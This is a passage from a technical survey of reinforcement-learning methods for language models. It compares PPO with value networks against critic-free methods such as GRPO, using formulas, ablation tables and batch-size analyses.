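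FlashREINFORCE keeps the division by answer length that Dr. GRPO removes. With a batch mean, the total positive and negative advantages are equal, but failed answers dominate the update if they are longer and every token has equal weight. Hu and colleagues continued one run from the same point with and without the division. After about 150 updates, 17.2% of answers reached the length limit with it and 45.3% without it. They suggest that a group mean may avoid this imbalance because answers to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths. The case for removing the division may therefore not apply when training uses a batch mean.

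The main comparison kept the loss and data the same and changed only the baseline and the allocation of 128 answers per update. One version used 128 prompts with one answer each and the batch mean as the baseline, while the other used 32 prompts with four answers each and the group mean. Over 30 evaluations of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the batch-mean version led by an average of 0.43 percentage points, less than the typical change of 0.8 points between evaluations.

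The choice of problems probably helped the batch mean. The model initially solved each training problem between 20% and 80% of the time, so the problems differed less in difficulty than the three prompts in the example. If success rates were spread evenly over that range, the mean squared multiplier would be 0.25 with the batch mean and 0.293 with RLOO using four answers. The batch mean would then be less noisy and would also cover four times as many prompts. A mixture of very easy and very hard problems would be a tougher test of the batch mean.

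The method also scaled to a 30-billion-parameter model, which trained stably for 1,450 updates. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method still gives all tokens in an answer the same advantage, and that a value network could assign credit more precisely in tasks with many turns.

### Why does this work for language models?

Experiments on control tasks suggest that policies learn less well without a value network. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with GRPO and with versions of PPO that replaced the value network with simpler baselines, using five tasks and ten seeds. PPO with a value network clearly performed best on every task except CartPole, where the goal is to balance a pole for up to 500 steps. Without discounting, none of the critic-free methods learned to run on HalfCheetah.

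The comparison favored PPO because its value network let it update the policy every 128 steps, while the critic-free methods collected full episodes. HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so PPO got almost eight times as many batches from the same amount of experience. More frequent updates are a benefit of bootstrapping, but the result does not show how much of PPO's lead came from a better baseline.

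Control agents usually start with random weights, whereas a pretrained language model already gives most of the probability to a few sensible tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this makes updates less noisy, so reducing noise further isn't worth the added bias. They tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on dialogue preferences with PPO at λ = 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, where a higher λ means less bias but more noise. The model obtained more reward with each increase in λ.

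This shows that bootstrapping hurt, but an inaccurate value network would produce the same pattern even if the updates were noisy. The runs with λ = 1 also used a learned baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the starting policy plays a role. They found that PPO clipped less than 5% of the loss on average and that removing the clip did no harm, so large, destructive updates were evidently rare.

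Liu and colleagues found that pretraining also affects how much the policy can learn. They used Dr. GRPO to train three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with different amounts of mathematical pretraining. Average accuracy rose from 3.3% to 6.8% for the original model, from 6.0% to 14.8% after further pretraining on mathematical text, and from 0.1% to 20.7% after additional pretraining on questions and answers. None of these runs used a value network, so they cannot show whether pretraining matters more without one.

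Transitions in text are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy's own sampling. This cannot explain the difference from the control experiments, because those simulators are also deterministic once an episode has begun. A more relevant advantage is that training on text can return to the same prompt, or to any point in an answer, as VinePPO does. De Oliveira and colleagues instead formed groups from parallel episodes with different random starting positions, so their group averages mixed the quality of the policy's actions with the difficulty of the start. Smaller groups did better in their tests, which they interpret as a sign that this grouping has limits. Giving every episode in a group the same starting state would be a fairer test of GRPO.

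A running robot earns reward at every step. One version of GRPO scored each action by the return for the whole episode, including rewards earned before the action, which it could not have affected. This adds noise that a value network avoids. A language model that gets a single score at the end has no earlier rewards to add such noise, and Ahmadian and colleagues argue that one can treat its whole answer as a single action. In their tests, REINFORCE with a running average of past rewards as its baseline did at least as well as token-by-token training with a learned baseline and λ = 1.

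A single final reward removes that source of noise, but it does not help locate the decisive steps. In the EVPO experiments, for example, PPO beat GRPO on Sokoban, where the main reward also depended on final success. Giving every step equal credit may be tolerable in mathematics because, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found, most steps barely change the chance of reaching the right answer.

**The Value-Gradient Hypothesis.** Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, propose that ordinary training already does some of the value network's work. In a transformer, the attention layers let each token use the internal features computed at earlier positions. When training makes a later token more or less likely, the gradient therefore flows back to those features too. The total gradient reaching the features $h_t$ at position $t$ is

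$$\hat\lambda_t = \frac{\partial}{\partial h_t}\sum_{k\ge t}A_k\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)$$

Asadulaev and colleagues argue that this approximates the value gradient, the direction in which changing the features would most increase expected reward. It is exact on average in an idealized model where every step is differentiable. Real tokens are chosen at random, and the gradient cannot pass through that choice. They bound the error this causes at each step by a constant times $\sqrt{H_t/\log|\mathcal V|}$, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy's choice and $|\mathcal V|$ is the vocabulary size. The approximation should therefore be best when the policy is nearly certain of the next token, as pretrained models often are.

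The hypothesis predicts that reinforcement learning will help most when this signal is strong and the model still has room to improve. To test this, the researchers took checkpoints from across the pretraining of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and trained each for 10 to 30 GRPO updates to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt. The predicted and actual gains had a rank correlation of about 0.60.

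That is weak evidence about credit assignment. The answer is a single label, so the task has no long chain of steps over which to assign credit. The prediction also multiplies the gradient signal by the room for improvement, which could account for most of the correlation. Asadulaev and colleagues describe the setup as "partially toy-like." PPO with a value network also sends gradients through the same attention layers, so those gradients alone cannot explain why removing the value network does so little harm. A stronger test would block the gradients between positions during GRPO training on long answers and measure how much performance falls, with and without a value network.

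## Why are value networks hard to train for language models, and what helps?

A value network has to be fairly accurate to improve on a group average, and on long answers it often isn't. Since early 2025, researchers have traced much of the problem to faults in how developers initialize the network, what they train it to predict and which answers they train it on. Most of these faults have simple fixes. It is less clear whether a network can compute the value of a partial answer in a single pass.

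### A misleading starting point

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with ordinary PPO. Its answers soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The problem was in the advantages rather than the reward, which came from a program that checked only the final answer and so was unlikely to favor short answers.

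Yuan and colleagues had started the value network as a copy of a reward model, as InstructGPT did. A reward model tends to score an answer lower the less complete it is. Used as a value network, it therefore predicts increasing reward as the answer gets longer, even if the chance of success hasn't changed. Advantage estimation then credits each rise to the tokens before it. If the prediction climbs by 0.001 per token and λ is 0.95, an early token gains about 0.001/(1 − 0.95) = 0.02 in advantage, whether the answer is right or wrong. Tokens near the end gain less because fewer rises remain. The team found this pattern in their run and argue that it led the policy to favor early tokens and stop producing long reasoning.

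Before the first policy update, they added a value pretraining stage in which they froze the policy, sampled answers from it, and trained the value network on the observed rewards. The answers then kept their length, which is good evidence that the value network's initialization had caused the collapse.

The amount of pretraining also affected the results. The value network's error fell quickly at first, which the researchers attribute to learning the general range of rewards, and then slowly as it learned to tell better tokens from worse ones. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The drop at 150 steps may be due to overfitting.

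Value networks initialized in other ways may need less pretraining. Venkatraman and colleagues started theirs from a copy of the policy with a new output layer and pretrained it for only 20 updates, although they expect that more pretraining would help.

### Getting the final reward to early tokens

With a fixed λ below 1, the final reward has almost no weight at the start of a long answer. At λ = 0.99, its weight 1,000 tokens before the end is about 0.00004. PPO normally uses the same λ to compute the policy's advantages and the value network's training targets, so this affects both. The target for an early token consists almost entirely of the network's own later predictions, so training mostly makes the network's predictions consistent with each other.

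Yuan and colleagues therefore used separate λ settings: 1 for the value network, so that its target at every token was the observed reward, and below 1 for the policy. With answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on AIME. Pretraining alone raised this to 29.4%, and adding the separate settings raised it to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. When they varied only the policy's λ, 0.95 and 0.99 both gave about 41%, while 0.9 gave 34.3% and 1 gave 29.4%. They conclude that noise does less harm when fitting a value network than when updating a policy.

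They also argue that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy's update. However, their derivation removes only the baseline term, and later value predictions still affect the update when the policy's λ is below 1.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, went on to adjust the policy's λ to the length $l$ of each answer:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

The weights on the one-step errors then add up to about $\alpha l$, so the estimate's lookahead is the same fraction of the answer, whatever its length. $\alpha$ sets that fraction. The table shows the weight of the final reward in the first token's advantage.

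| Policy's λ | 1,000-token answer | 8,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.99 | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| Length-adaptive, α = 0.05 (VAPO) | 0.0000002% | 0.0000002% |
| Length-adaptive, α = 0.4 | 8% | 8% |
| Fixed at 0.999888 | 89% | 41% |

VAPO's setting makes the final reward's weight on the first token independent of the answer's length, but that weight is still almost zero. Only about the last tenth of an answer gets much of the reward directly. The training signal for earlier tokens has to come mainly from the value network, which explains why VAPO depends so heavily on training that network well. The ablations with a 32-billion-parameter model fit this explanation.

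| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ settings | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| DAPO (no value network) | 50 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 or 61. VAPO has four other changes, including a looser upper clip and an extra loss for imitating correct answers, and removing any one of them lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. The drops from all seven ablations add up to 123 points, although the full method gained only 55 over PPO. The fixes evidently depend on one another, so the ablations can't show how much of the gain each one accounts for. They do show that a value network can fail badly when just one part of its training is wrong.

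### Best Practice Critic Optimization

By 2026 these fixes were well known, but training with a value network could still be unstable. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) looked for the remaining causes by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound method should reach a success rate of nearly 100% on these problems, so a failure suggests a problem with the optimization rather than the model's ability. They changed the method one step at a time and used AIME 2025 to check for overfitting.

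Training collapsed in their starting setup, PPO with λ = 1. PPO's clip limits the relative change in a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but a rare token's can rise only from 0.001 to 0.0012. They first switched to DPPO, a variant that limits the absolute change instead, and training became stable. Lowering λ to 0.99 made it unstable again. With λ below 1, the advantages also depend on the value network's predictions for later tokens, so this setting was a good stress test for the next changes.

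The next step was to bound the predictions. If rewards are 0 or 1, the expected reward must lie between them, but the usual output layer can produce any number. Qi and colleagues passed its output $z$ through a function that keeps the prediction within the reward range:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right)$$

This removed the extreme predictions, and the training reward approached 1.

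They then replaced the bootstrapped value targets with observed rewards, as Yuan and colleagues had done. This made training faster and steadier and corrected a misleading diagnostic. Explained variance had been close to 1 even while training was unstable, because they had measured it against targets that contained the network's own predictions.

For example, suppose the policy solves each of two prompts half the time, but the value network predicts 0.9 throughout answers to one and 0.1 throughout answers to the other. With λ = 0.99, the targets for early tokens in long answers are also almost exactly 0.9 and 0.1, so explained variance measured against these targets is close to 1. Measured against the rewards, the prediction errors have a variance of 0.41 and the rewards a variance of 0.25, so explained variance is 1 − 0.41/0.25 = −0.64, which is worse than the 0 that a constant prediction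 would get. Developers should therefore measure explained variance against observed rewards.

Qi and colleagues then stopped normalizing advantages. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's average advantage and divide by its standard deviation. If the policy succeeds 99% of the time and the value network correctly predicts 0.99, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so dividing by it makes the update about ten times as large when the policy has little left to learn. Subtracting the average can also turn a small positive advantage into a negative one. Without normalization, the training reward was about the same, but accuracy on AIME 2025 held up better.

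Finally, they compared settings of the policy's λ. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 soon declined. Setting λ to 1 avoided this decline but slowed training. A length-adaptive λ with α = 0.4 gave the best compromise.

The method also worked at larger scale. Qi and colleagues compared it with Dr. GRPO using the same number of answers per update, but their method sampled one answer per prompt and Dr. GRPO sampled 16. Their method did better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on about 40,000 problems. It also did better with one version of a 30-billion-parameter model and about equally well with another. One of these larger models stopped improving after 100 steps when trained with a value network that used separate λ settings, a length-adaptive λ and normalized advantages, but no bounds. The bounds and unnormalized advantages therefore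 both seem to matter beyond the small test, although removing normalization brought only a modest gain on the larger dataset. The comparison with Dr. GRPO did not count the computation and memory that the value network needs.

### Unfinished answers and noisy prompts

Training usually cuts off answers at a length limit. A cut-off answer may get no reward even if the reasoning was going well, so developers often exclude such answers from policy updates. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang et al., 2026) showed that also excluding them from the value network's training changes what the policy learns.

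Zhou and colleagues proved that if the policy and value networks both ignore unfinished answers and the value network is accurate, training maximizes the average score of finished answers. It would therefore favor a policy that finishes only 20% of its answers but averages 0.8 on those over one that finishes 90% and averages 0.5. If unfinished answers score 0, the first policy averages 0.16 overall and the second 0.45.

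This happened when a 9-billion-parameter model was trained on open-ended coding problems. The score of finished answers rose while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%. The fix is to exclude unfinished answers from the policy's update but still train the value network on them. The value network then predicts 0.45 for the first policy instead of 0.5, so finished answers have an average advantage of 0.05 and finishing becomes more likely. This worked better than the alternatives, but reward still dropped suddenly during training.

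Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining instability partly to differences in noise between prompts. For a linear output layer, the average squared gradient of the value loss is proportional to

$$\big(V(s)-\mathbb{E}[R\mid s]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(R\mid s)$$

The first term is the network's error, and the second is the variation in reward between answers. As predictions improve, the second term dominates, and prompts with highly variable rewards have the most influence on the update. EasyPPO divides each prompt's value loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. The same division distorts GRPO's policy objective by changing how much each prompt counts. In the value loss, it only affects how the network learns, because the best prediction for each prompt is still its average reward.

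EasyPPO also splits each batch into four parts for the value network's updates. Gradient clipping shrinks any update above a fixed size, so one extreme answer can reduce the influence of every other answer in its batch. Smaller batches limit this effect but average out less noise. In an ablation without the noise weighting, splitting the batch turned a temporary drop in performance into a lasting collapse.

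EasyPPO's best validation scores beat ordinary PPO's by 1.9 points on coding, 1.5 on AIME 2024 and 3.7 on answering questions with a search engine. Each method was run only once per task, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The evidence on stability is stronger. In a separate coding test with three runs per method, none of the EasyPPO runs collapsed, but two of the three runs that only excluded unfinished answers from the policy's update did.

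### Predictions that are too flat

Even a stable value network may miss the step where an answer goes wrong. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, estimated the true value at 19 points in each of 64 answers by sampling at least 128 continuations from each point. These values often changed sharply between neighboring points, but the value network's predictions barely moved, which the researchers call value flattening.

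One cause they propose comes from using the final reward as the target at every token. If the predictions $V_t$ over the tokens of an answer have the average $m$, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{mean}_t\big[(V_t-R)^2\big] = (m-R)^2+\operatorname{Var}_t(V_t)$$

The second part penalizes any variation within the answer. This penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because with unlimited data the same loss is lowest when every prediction equals the true value. But in practice, most partial answers appear only once in training. Li and colleagues also point out that neighboring tokens have almost identical inputs and produce similar gradients, so training on every token repeats nearly the same update many times and pulls nearby predictions together.

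The SP³O method trains the value network at only three points in each answer, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, plus one at 95% for long answers. The network still makes a prediction at every token. This training reduced the network's error by 11% to 36%, depending on the point in the answer, and improved the policy. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks and six general reasoning benchmarks.

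| Model size | Task | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Mathematics | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| 4 billion | General reasoning | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| 8 billion | Mathematics | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| 8 billion | General reasoning | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

One ablation doesn't fit the explanation well. Training at three random points gave only 36.6% accuracy on mathematics with the smaller model, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random points also limit the penalty to three predictions and usually lie far apart, so by that explanation they should have captured much of the benefit. Covering the end of the answer seems to matter too. Without the extra point at 95%, accuracy was 44.1%, and the policy repeated itself far more often.

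### Can a network compute the value in one pass?

*Bringing Value Models Back* (April 2026) challenges an assumption behind the fixes so far, that a value network can predict well if trained properly. The researchers froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained value networks of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict its success, with ten random seeds per size. The average error was about the same at every size, but errors varied sharply between seeds.

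One explanation comes from complexity theory. A transformer applies the same number of layers to every input, however hard the question is. Theorists have shown that a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class for circuits of fixed depth. Most theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in a number of steps that grows polynomially with input size. Some problems in P seem to require a long chain of steps, each depending on the last. Earlier work constructed tasks in which computing the value is as hard as any problem in P. If TC⁰ and P differ, no one-pass transformer can compute those values exactly, even with more parameters. Writing out intermediate reasoning allows more steps, which removes the limit if the reasoning can be long enough.

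Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC) has the value network reason in text before it predicts. GenAC splits each answer into segments of about 120 tokens. After each segment, the value network writes about 300 tokens of analysis and gives a score from 0 to 10, which GenAC converts to a prediction $\hat v$ between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning trains the value network with the reward $1-(R-\hat v)^2$, where $R$ is 1 if the policy's answer was correct and 0 if not. On average, this reward is highest when $\hat v$ equals the true chance that the answer is correct.

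The prompt also includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because a value depends on which policy is solving the problem. Even with this information, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter network. A much stronger model can evaluate the reasoning but still be wrong about how likely a weaker model is to complete it.

The reasoning value network's prediction error was 20% lower than the one-pass network's on problems like those in training, and about 50% lower on AIME 2024 and on graduate-level science questions. When choosing the best of eight possible next segments, the reasoning network was right 33% of the time and the one-pass network 20%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Errors also fell steadily as network size increased.

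The effect on the policy was smaller. GenAC averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks in a single run. Over three runs each, PPO with a pretrained one-pass value network averaged 50.9% and GRPO averaged 50.0%. The best PPO run reached 51.2%. GenAC also used about 2.1 times as much computation per update as PPO.

The complexity argument has limited force because it concerns exact values in tasks that theorists built to be hard. A value network is a useful baseline whenever its errors are smaller than those of the alternative. A partial answer also contains the policy's reasoning so far, so the value network doesn't have to redo those steps. It only has to anticipate the remaining ones, which is hardest near the start of the answer.

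Later experiments suggest that training faults caused part of the failure. The scaling test trained one-pass networks to predict the observed reward at every token, a practice Li and colleagues link to flat predictions. SP³O reduced those errors without giving the network more computation. Qi and colleagues' one-pass networks matched or beat a group average with policies of up to 30 billion parameters, and larger value networks did lead to better policies in the Asymmetric PPO experiments.

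Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *TPPO*, using Tracking-Value PPO, a different method from the T-PPO described earlier. They measured how often a value network correctly predicted whether the chance of success would rise or fall between two points in an answer. With ordinary PPO, accuracy was 50.3% at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, no better than guessing.

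They then redesigned the output using Bayes' rule. If $V$ is the chance of success, each new token $a_t$ changes its log-odds by

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})}-\log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}=\log\frac{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,\text{success})}{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,\text{failure})}$$

In the train question, treating the times as decimals lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1, so the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.11, a factor of 13.5. That step must therefore be 13.5 times as common in failing answers as in successful ones. The TPPO network outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total to a probability. It still reads the answer in one pass, and a fixed-depth circuit can do the extra addition, so the theoretical limit still applies.

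With the policy held fixed, the new design predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard network with the same loss. Average mathematics scores were still higher than with PPO, by 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter policy and 8.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. A one-pass network can therefore be very useful even if it judges individual steps poorly. The low accuracy also leaves room for a network that reasons before judging, if developers can reduce the compute it needs enough.

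### Information that only the value network sees

Another way to help the value network is to give it the result of reasoning it would otherwise have to do. Developers discard the network after training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. Venkatraman and colleagues call this a privileged value function. As explained earlier, the extra information adds no bias when λ = 1 as long as it is independent of the current token, given the text so far. This condition rules out any later feedback on the answer being scored.

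The prompt, the partial answer and the current policy determine the chance of success, so a perfect value network would not improve if it also saw a reference solution or other answers to the same prompt. This extra information helps real networks because it makes the chance of success easier to work out. For example, a network without the solution to a Sudoku puzzle has to solve much of the grid before it can tell whether a move was right.

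Venkatraman and colleagues compared privileged and ordinary value networks on models with 4 billion parameters, using two or three seeds per task. The privileged network led to better policies in all four comparisons.

| Task | Extra information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed puzzles, one answer per prompt | Correct answer | Kept improving after the ordinary network leveled off |
| Mixed puzzles, eight answers per prompt | Correct answer | Small gain; both networks beat the group average |
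| Predicting program inputs and outputs | Three other answers and their rewards | Beat the group average, which the ordinary network did not |
| Sudoku | Completed grid | Largest gain over the ordinary network |

Explained variance against observed rewards was also higher on every task, with the largest gap on Sudoku. Since λ was 1 throughout, the better policies must have come from less noisy updates.

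Qi and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the data. On about 40,000 mathematics problems, showing the value network the correct answers sped up training and improved accuracy on AIME 2025. On their set of 1,460 problems, doing so also sped up training, but accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked earlier and then fell, a sign of overfitting. When a language model graded answers against a rubric, showing the rubric to the value network raised explained variance but did not improve the policy. They suggest that the task may have been too simple to benefit.

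A privileged network can still be inaccurate early in training, and some tasks have no reference solution. TETHER, the mixture of group and learned baselines described earlier, needs only the rewards of the other answers. With $B$ as their average and $V$ as the value network's prediction, the baseline is

$$b=(1-\rho)B+\rho V, \qquad \rho^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-B)(V-B)]}{\mathbb{E}[(V-B)^2]}$$

where $\rho^*$, limited to the range from 0 to 1, is the weight that best predicts the rewards. TETHER starts with ρ at 0, which is the plain group average, and updates it gradually after each batch. Each batch uses a ρ fitted only to earlier batches, and $B$ leaves out the reward of the answer being scored, so the mixture adds no bias. EVPO, by contrast, switches completely from one baseline to the other.

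Mixing the two baselines helps most when they make different errors. In the earlier three-prompt example, the better value network and the average of a group of eight each have an error variance of about 0.02. If their errors are independent, an equal mixture halves that to about 0.01. The mean squared multiplier then falls from 0.164 to 0.153, the same as with a group of 16 and no value network.

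In the experiments, ρ usually settled well away from both 0 and 1, so both baselines contributed. Surprisingly, it was highest on Sudoku, where training with the ordinary value network did worst compared with training with the group average. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that bad predictions early in training slowed the policy's learning, and that the delay compounded even after the predictions improved.

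## When does a value network produce a better policy?

A value network helps most when each update uses few answers and the task is long. With larger batches, averaging removes much of the noise that a value network would, and GRPO usually performs as well. Most comparisons from 2025 and 2026 tested only one batch size, which explains some of their conflicting results. Differences in tuning and task explain others.

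### How batch size can change which method is better

Wei and colleagues compare training methods by the direction of their updates. Optimizers such as AdamW largely rescale each update, so the gradient's direction matters more than its length. They measure how good that direction is with two numbers. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient and the true gradient, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient estimate from one answer, divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

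Averaging over $B$ answers leaves the average gradient unchanged, but the remaining noise multiplies the expected squared length of the estimate by $1+\nu/B$. The expected cosine between the batch's gradient and the true gradient is therefore about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Larger batches shrink $\nu/B$ but cannot raise the cosine above $c$. When the batch is much smaller than $\nu$, the cosine is roughly $c\sqrt{B/\nu}$, so doubling the cosine takes four times as many answers.

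If GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, its alignment is 1, because including an answer's own reward in the group average changes only the gradient's length. PPO's value network can lower the noise, but bootstrapping from inaccurate predictions also lowers the alignment. Suppose PPO has $c=0.9$ and $\nu=200$, while GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$. The expected cosines are then:

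| Answers per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 1,024 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 3,200 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 16,384 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Let $k$ be the square of PPO's alignment divided by GRPO's, which is 0.81 here. Setting the two expected cosines equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO:

$$B^*=\frac{k\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}}-\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1-k}=\frac{0.81\times 1{,}000-200}{1-0.81}\approx 3{,}200$$

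If PPO bootstrapped less, GRPO would need far more answers per update to overtake it. With $c=0.99$ and $\nu=400$ for PPO, GRPO would need about 29,000. Both cosines would then be about 0.98, so the methods would be practically tied.

Longer tasks can also delay the crossover. For a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of an episode with $H$ actions, Wei and colleagues prove that the noise scale without a baseline is at most $CH/\lVert g\rVert^2-1$, where $g$ is the true gradient and $C$ is an upper limit on the average squared gradient of one action's log-probability. This is only an upper bound, so the noise scale need not grow with length. But if a longer task doubled both methods' noise scales, $B^*$ would double too.

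### Results from 1,200 training runs

To test this account, Wei and colleagues trained PPO and GRPO with the same policy objective, starting policy and number of answers per update. PPO sampled one answer per prompt and GRPO usually sampled 16. PPO used length-adaptive λ with three values of α, so about 0.005%, 14% or 51% of the final reward reached the first token. PPO therefore relied most on the value network's later predictions at the lowest α.

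The control tasks were Pendulum, in which the policy swings a pole up and balances it, and HalfCheetah. Each episode lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, with one reward at the end. For mathematics, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write answers of up to 4,096 tokens. For terminal tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model ran shell commands for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests scored the final state of the system.

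The table shows which method led as batch size increased. Batch sizes are in answers or episodes per update, and a lead is a gap of more than twice its standard error.

| Task | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
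| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Tied at 65,536 | Tied at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tied at 16,384 | PPO still leads at 16,384 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | PPO loses its lead from 256 | PPO still leads at 65,536 | PPO still leads at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | PPO loses its lead from 1,024 | PPO loses its lead from 256 |
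| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Tied at 2,048 | Tied at 2,048 |

GRPO usually needed larger batches as episodes grew longer. At the same episode length, HalfCheetah was always less favorable to GRPO than Pendulum. This may be because HalfCheetah's policy controls six joints instead of one, but the two tasks also have different physics and rewards.

Bootstrapping mattered at large batch sizes but was not essential. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1, which uses the value network only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size.

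Wei and colleagues also measured gradients in the control tasks, using about two million episodes to estimate each true gradient. The formula predicted the cosines well, with a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum. GRPO's noise scale on HalfCheetah rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. PPO's average gradient was less well aligned with the true gradient than GRPO's at every HalfCheetah checkpoint after training began, but PPO's gradient estimates were less noisy in only 66 of 90 comparisons. A value network therefore does not always reduce noise, which is the reason for accepting its bias.

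The language-model scores follow the same broad pattern. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and average reward on two sets of terminal tasks, both in percent.

| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
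| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal tasks | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal tasks | 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal tasks | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, PPO with α = 0.1 reached only 46.9% at the largest batch size. Larger batches removed most of the noise but not the bias.

**Compute.** On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 episodes per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The 91 hours exclude about 50 hours of pretraining for the value network, which all the PPO runs shared. Including all 50 hours brings the total to 141, still less than half of GRPO's 342. At 2,048 episodes per update, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. On these tasks, PPO would therefore be the better choice for a developer with little compute, but one who can run large batches has little reason to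 train a value network.

The evidence is weakest for the terminal tasks, because each setting had only one training run, compared with three for the mathematics tasks. The standard errors measure variation across repeated evaluations of the same trained model, so they do not include differences between runs. PPO led in all four comparisons at the two smaller batch sizes, but those comparisons used only two GRPO runs. Differences of a few points are also hard to interpret, because at 512 episodes per update, α = 0.5 beat α = 1.5 by 4.3 points on held-out training tasks but trailed it by 1.3 points on the test benchmarks.

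PPO's value network also had privileged information. It received the correct answer and a solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state on terminal tasks. Wei and colleagues trained a second value network for mathematics without this information. At the last token, it explained 53% of the variance in rewards, compared with 97% for the privileged network, but the resulting policies scored within 0.3 points of each other on the test benchmarks. This may be because the two networks' predictions were about equally good near the start of an answer. Wei and colleagues did not make this comparison on terminal tasks, so PPO's lead there may depend on access to the hidden tests.

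All the language-model runs used the same policy learning rate at every batch size and a fixed number of updates. Tuning the learning rate for each batch size could move the crossover. Each task also used only one starting model, so the results do not show how the crossover changes with model size.

### Why long agent tasks favor one answer per prompt

Waiting for a group's slowest answer is especially wasteful on agent tasks, where some attempts take far longer than others. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes severe GPU idle time when training waits for long episodes. Z.ai therefore trains asynchronously, as in FlashREINFORCE, running generation and policy updates at the same time.

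Group baselines work poorly when training updates the policy while attempts are still running. Suppose the policy attempts the same coding task eight times. Seven attempts take 10 minutes, the eighth takes an hour, and training updates the policy every five minutes. GRPO can't compute advantages for the seven finished attempts until the eighth finishes 50 minutes later, after ten more updates. The GPUs can work on other tasks during the wait, but the attempts come from an increasingly outdated policy. With a value network, training can use each attempt as soon as it finishes.

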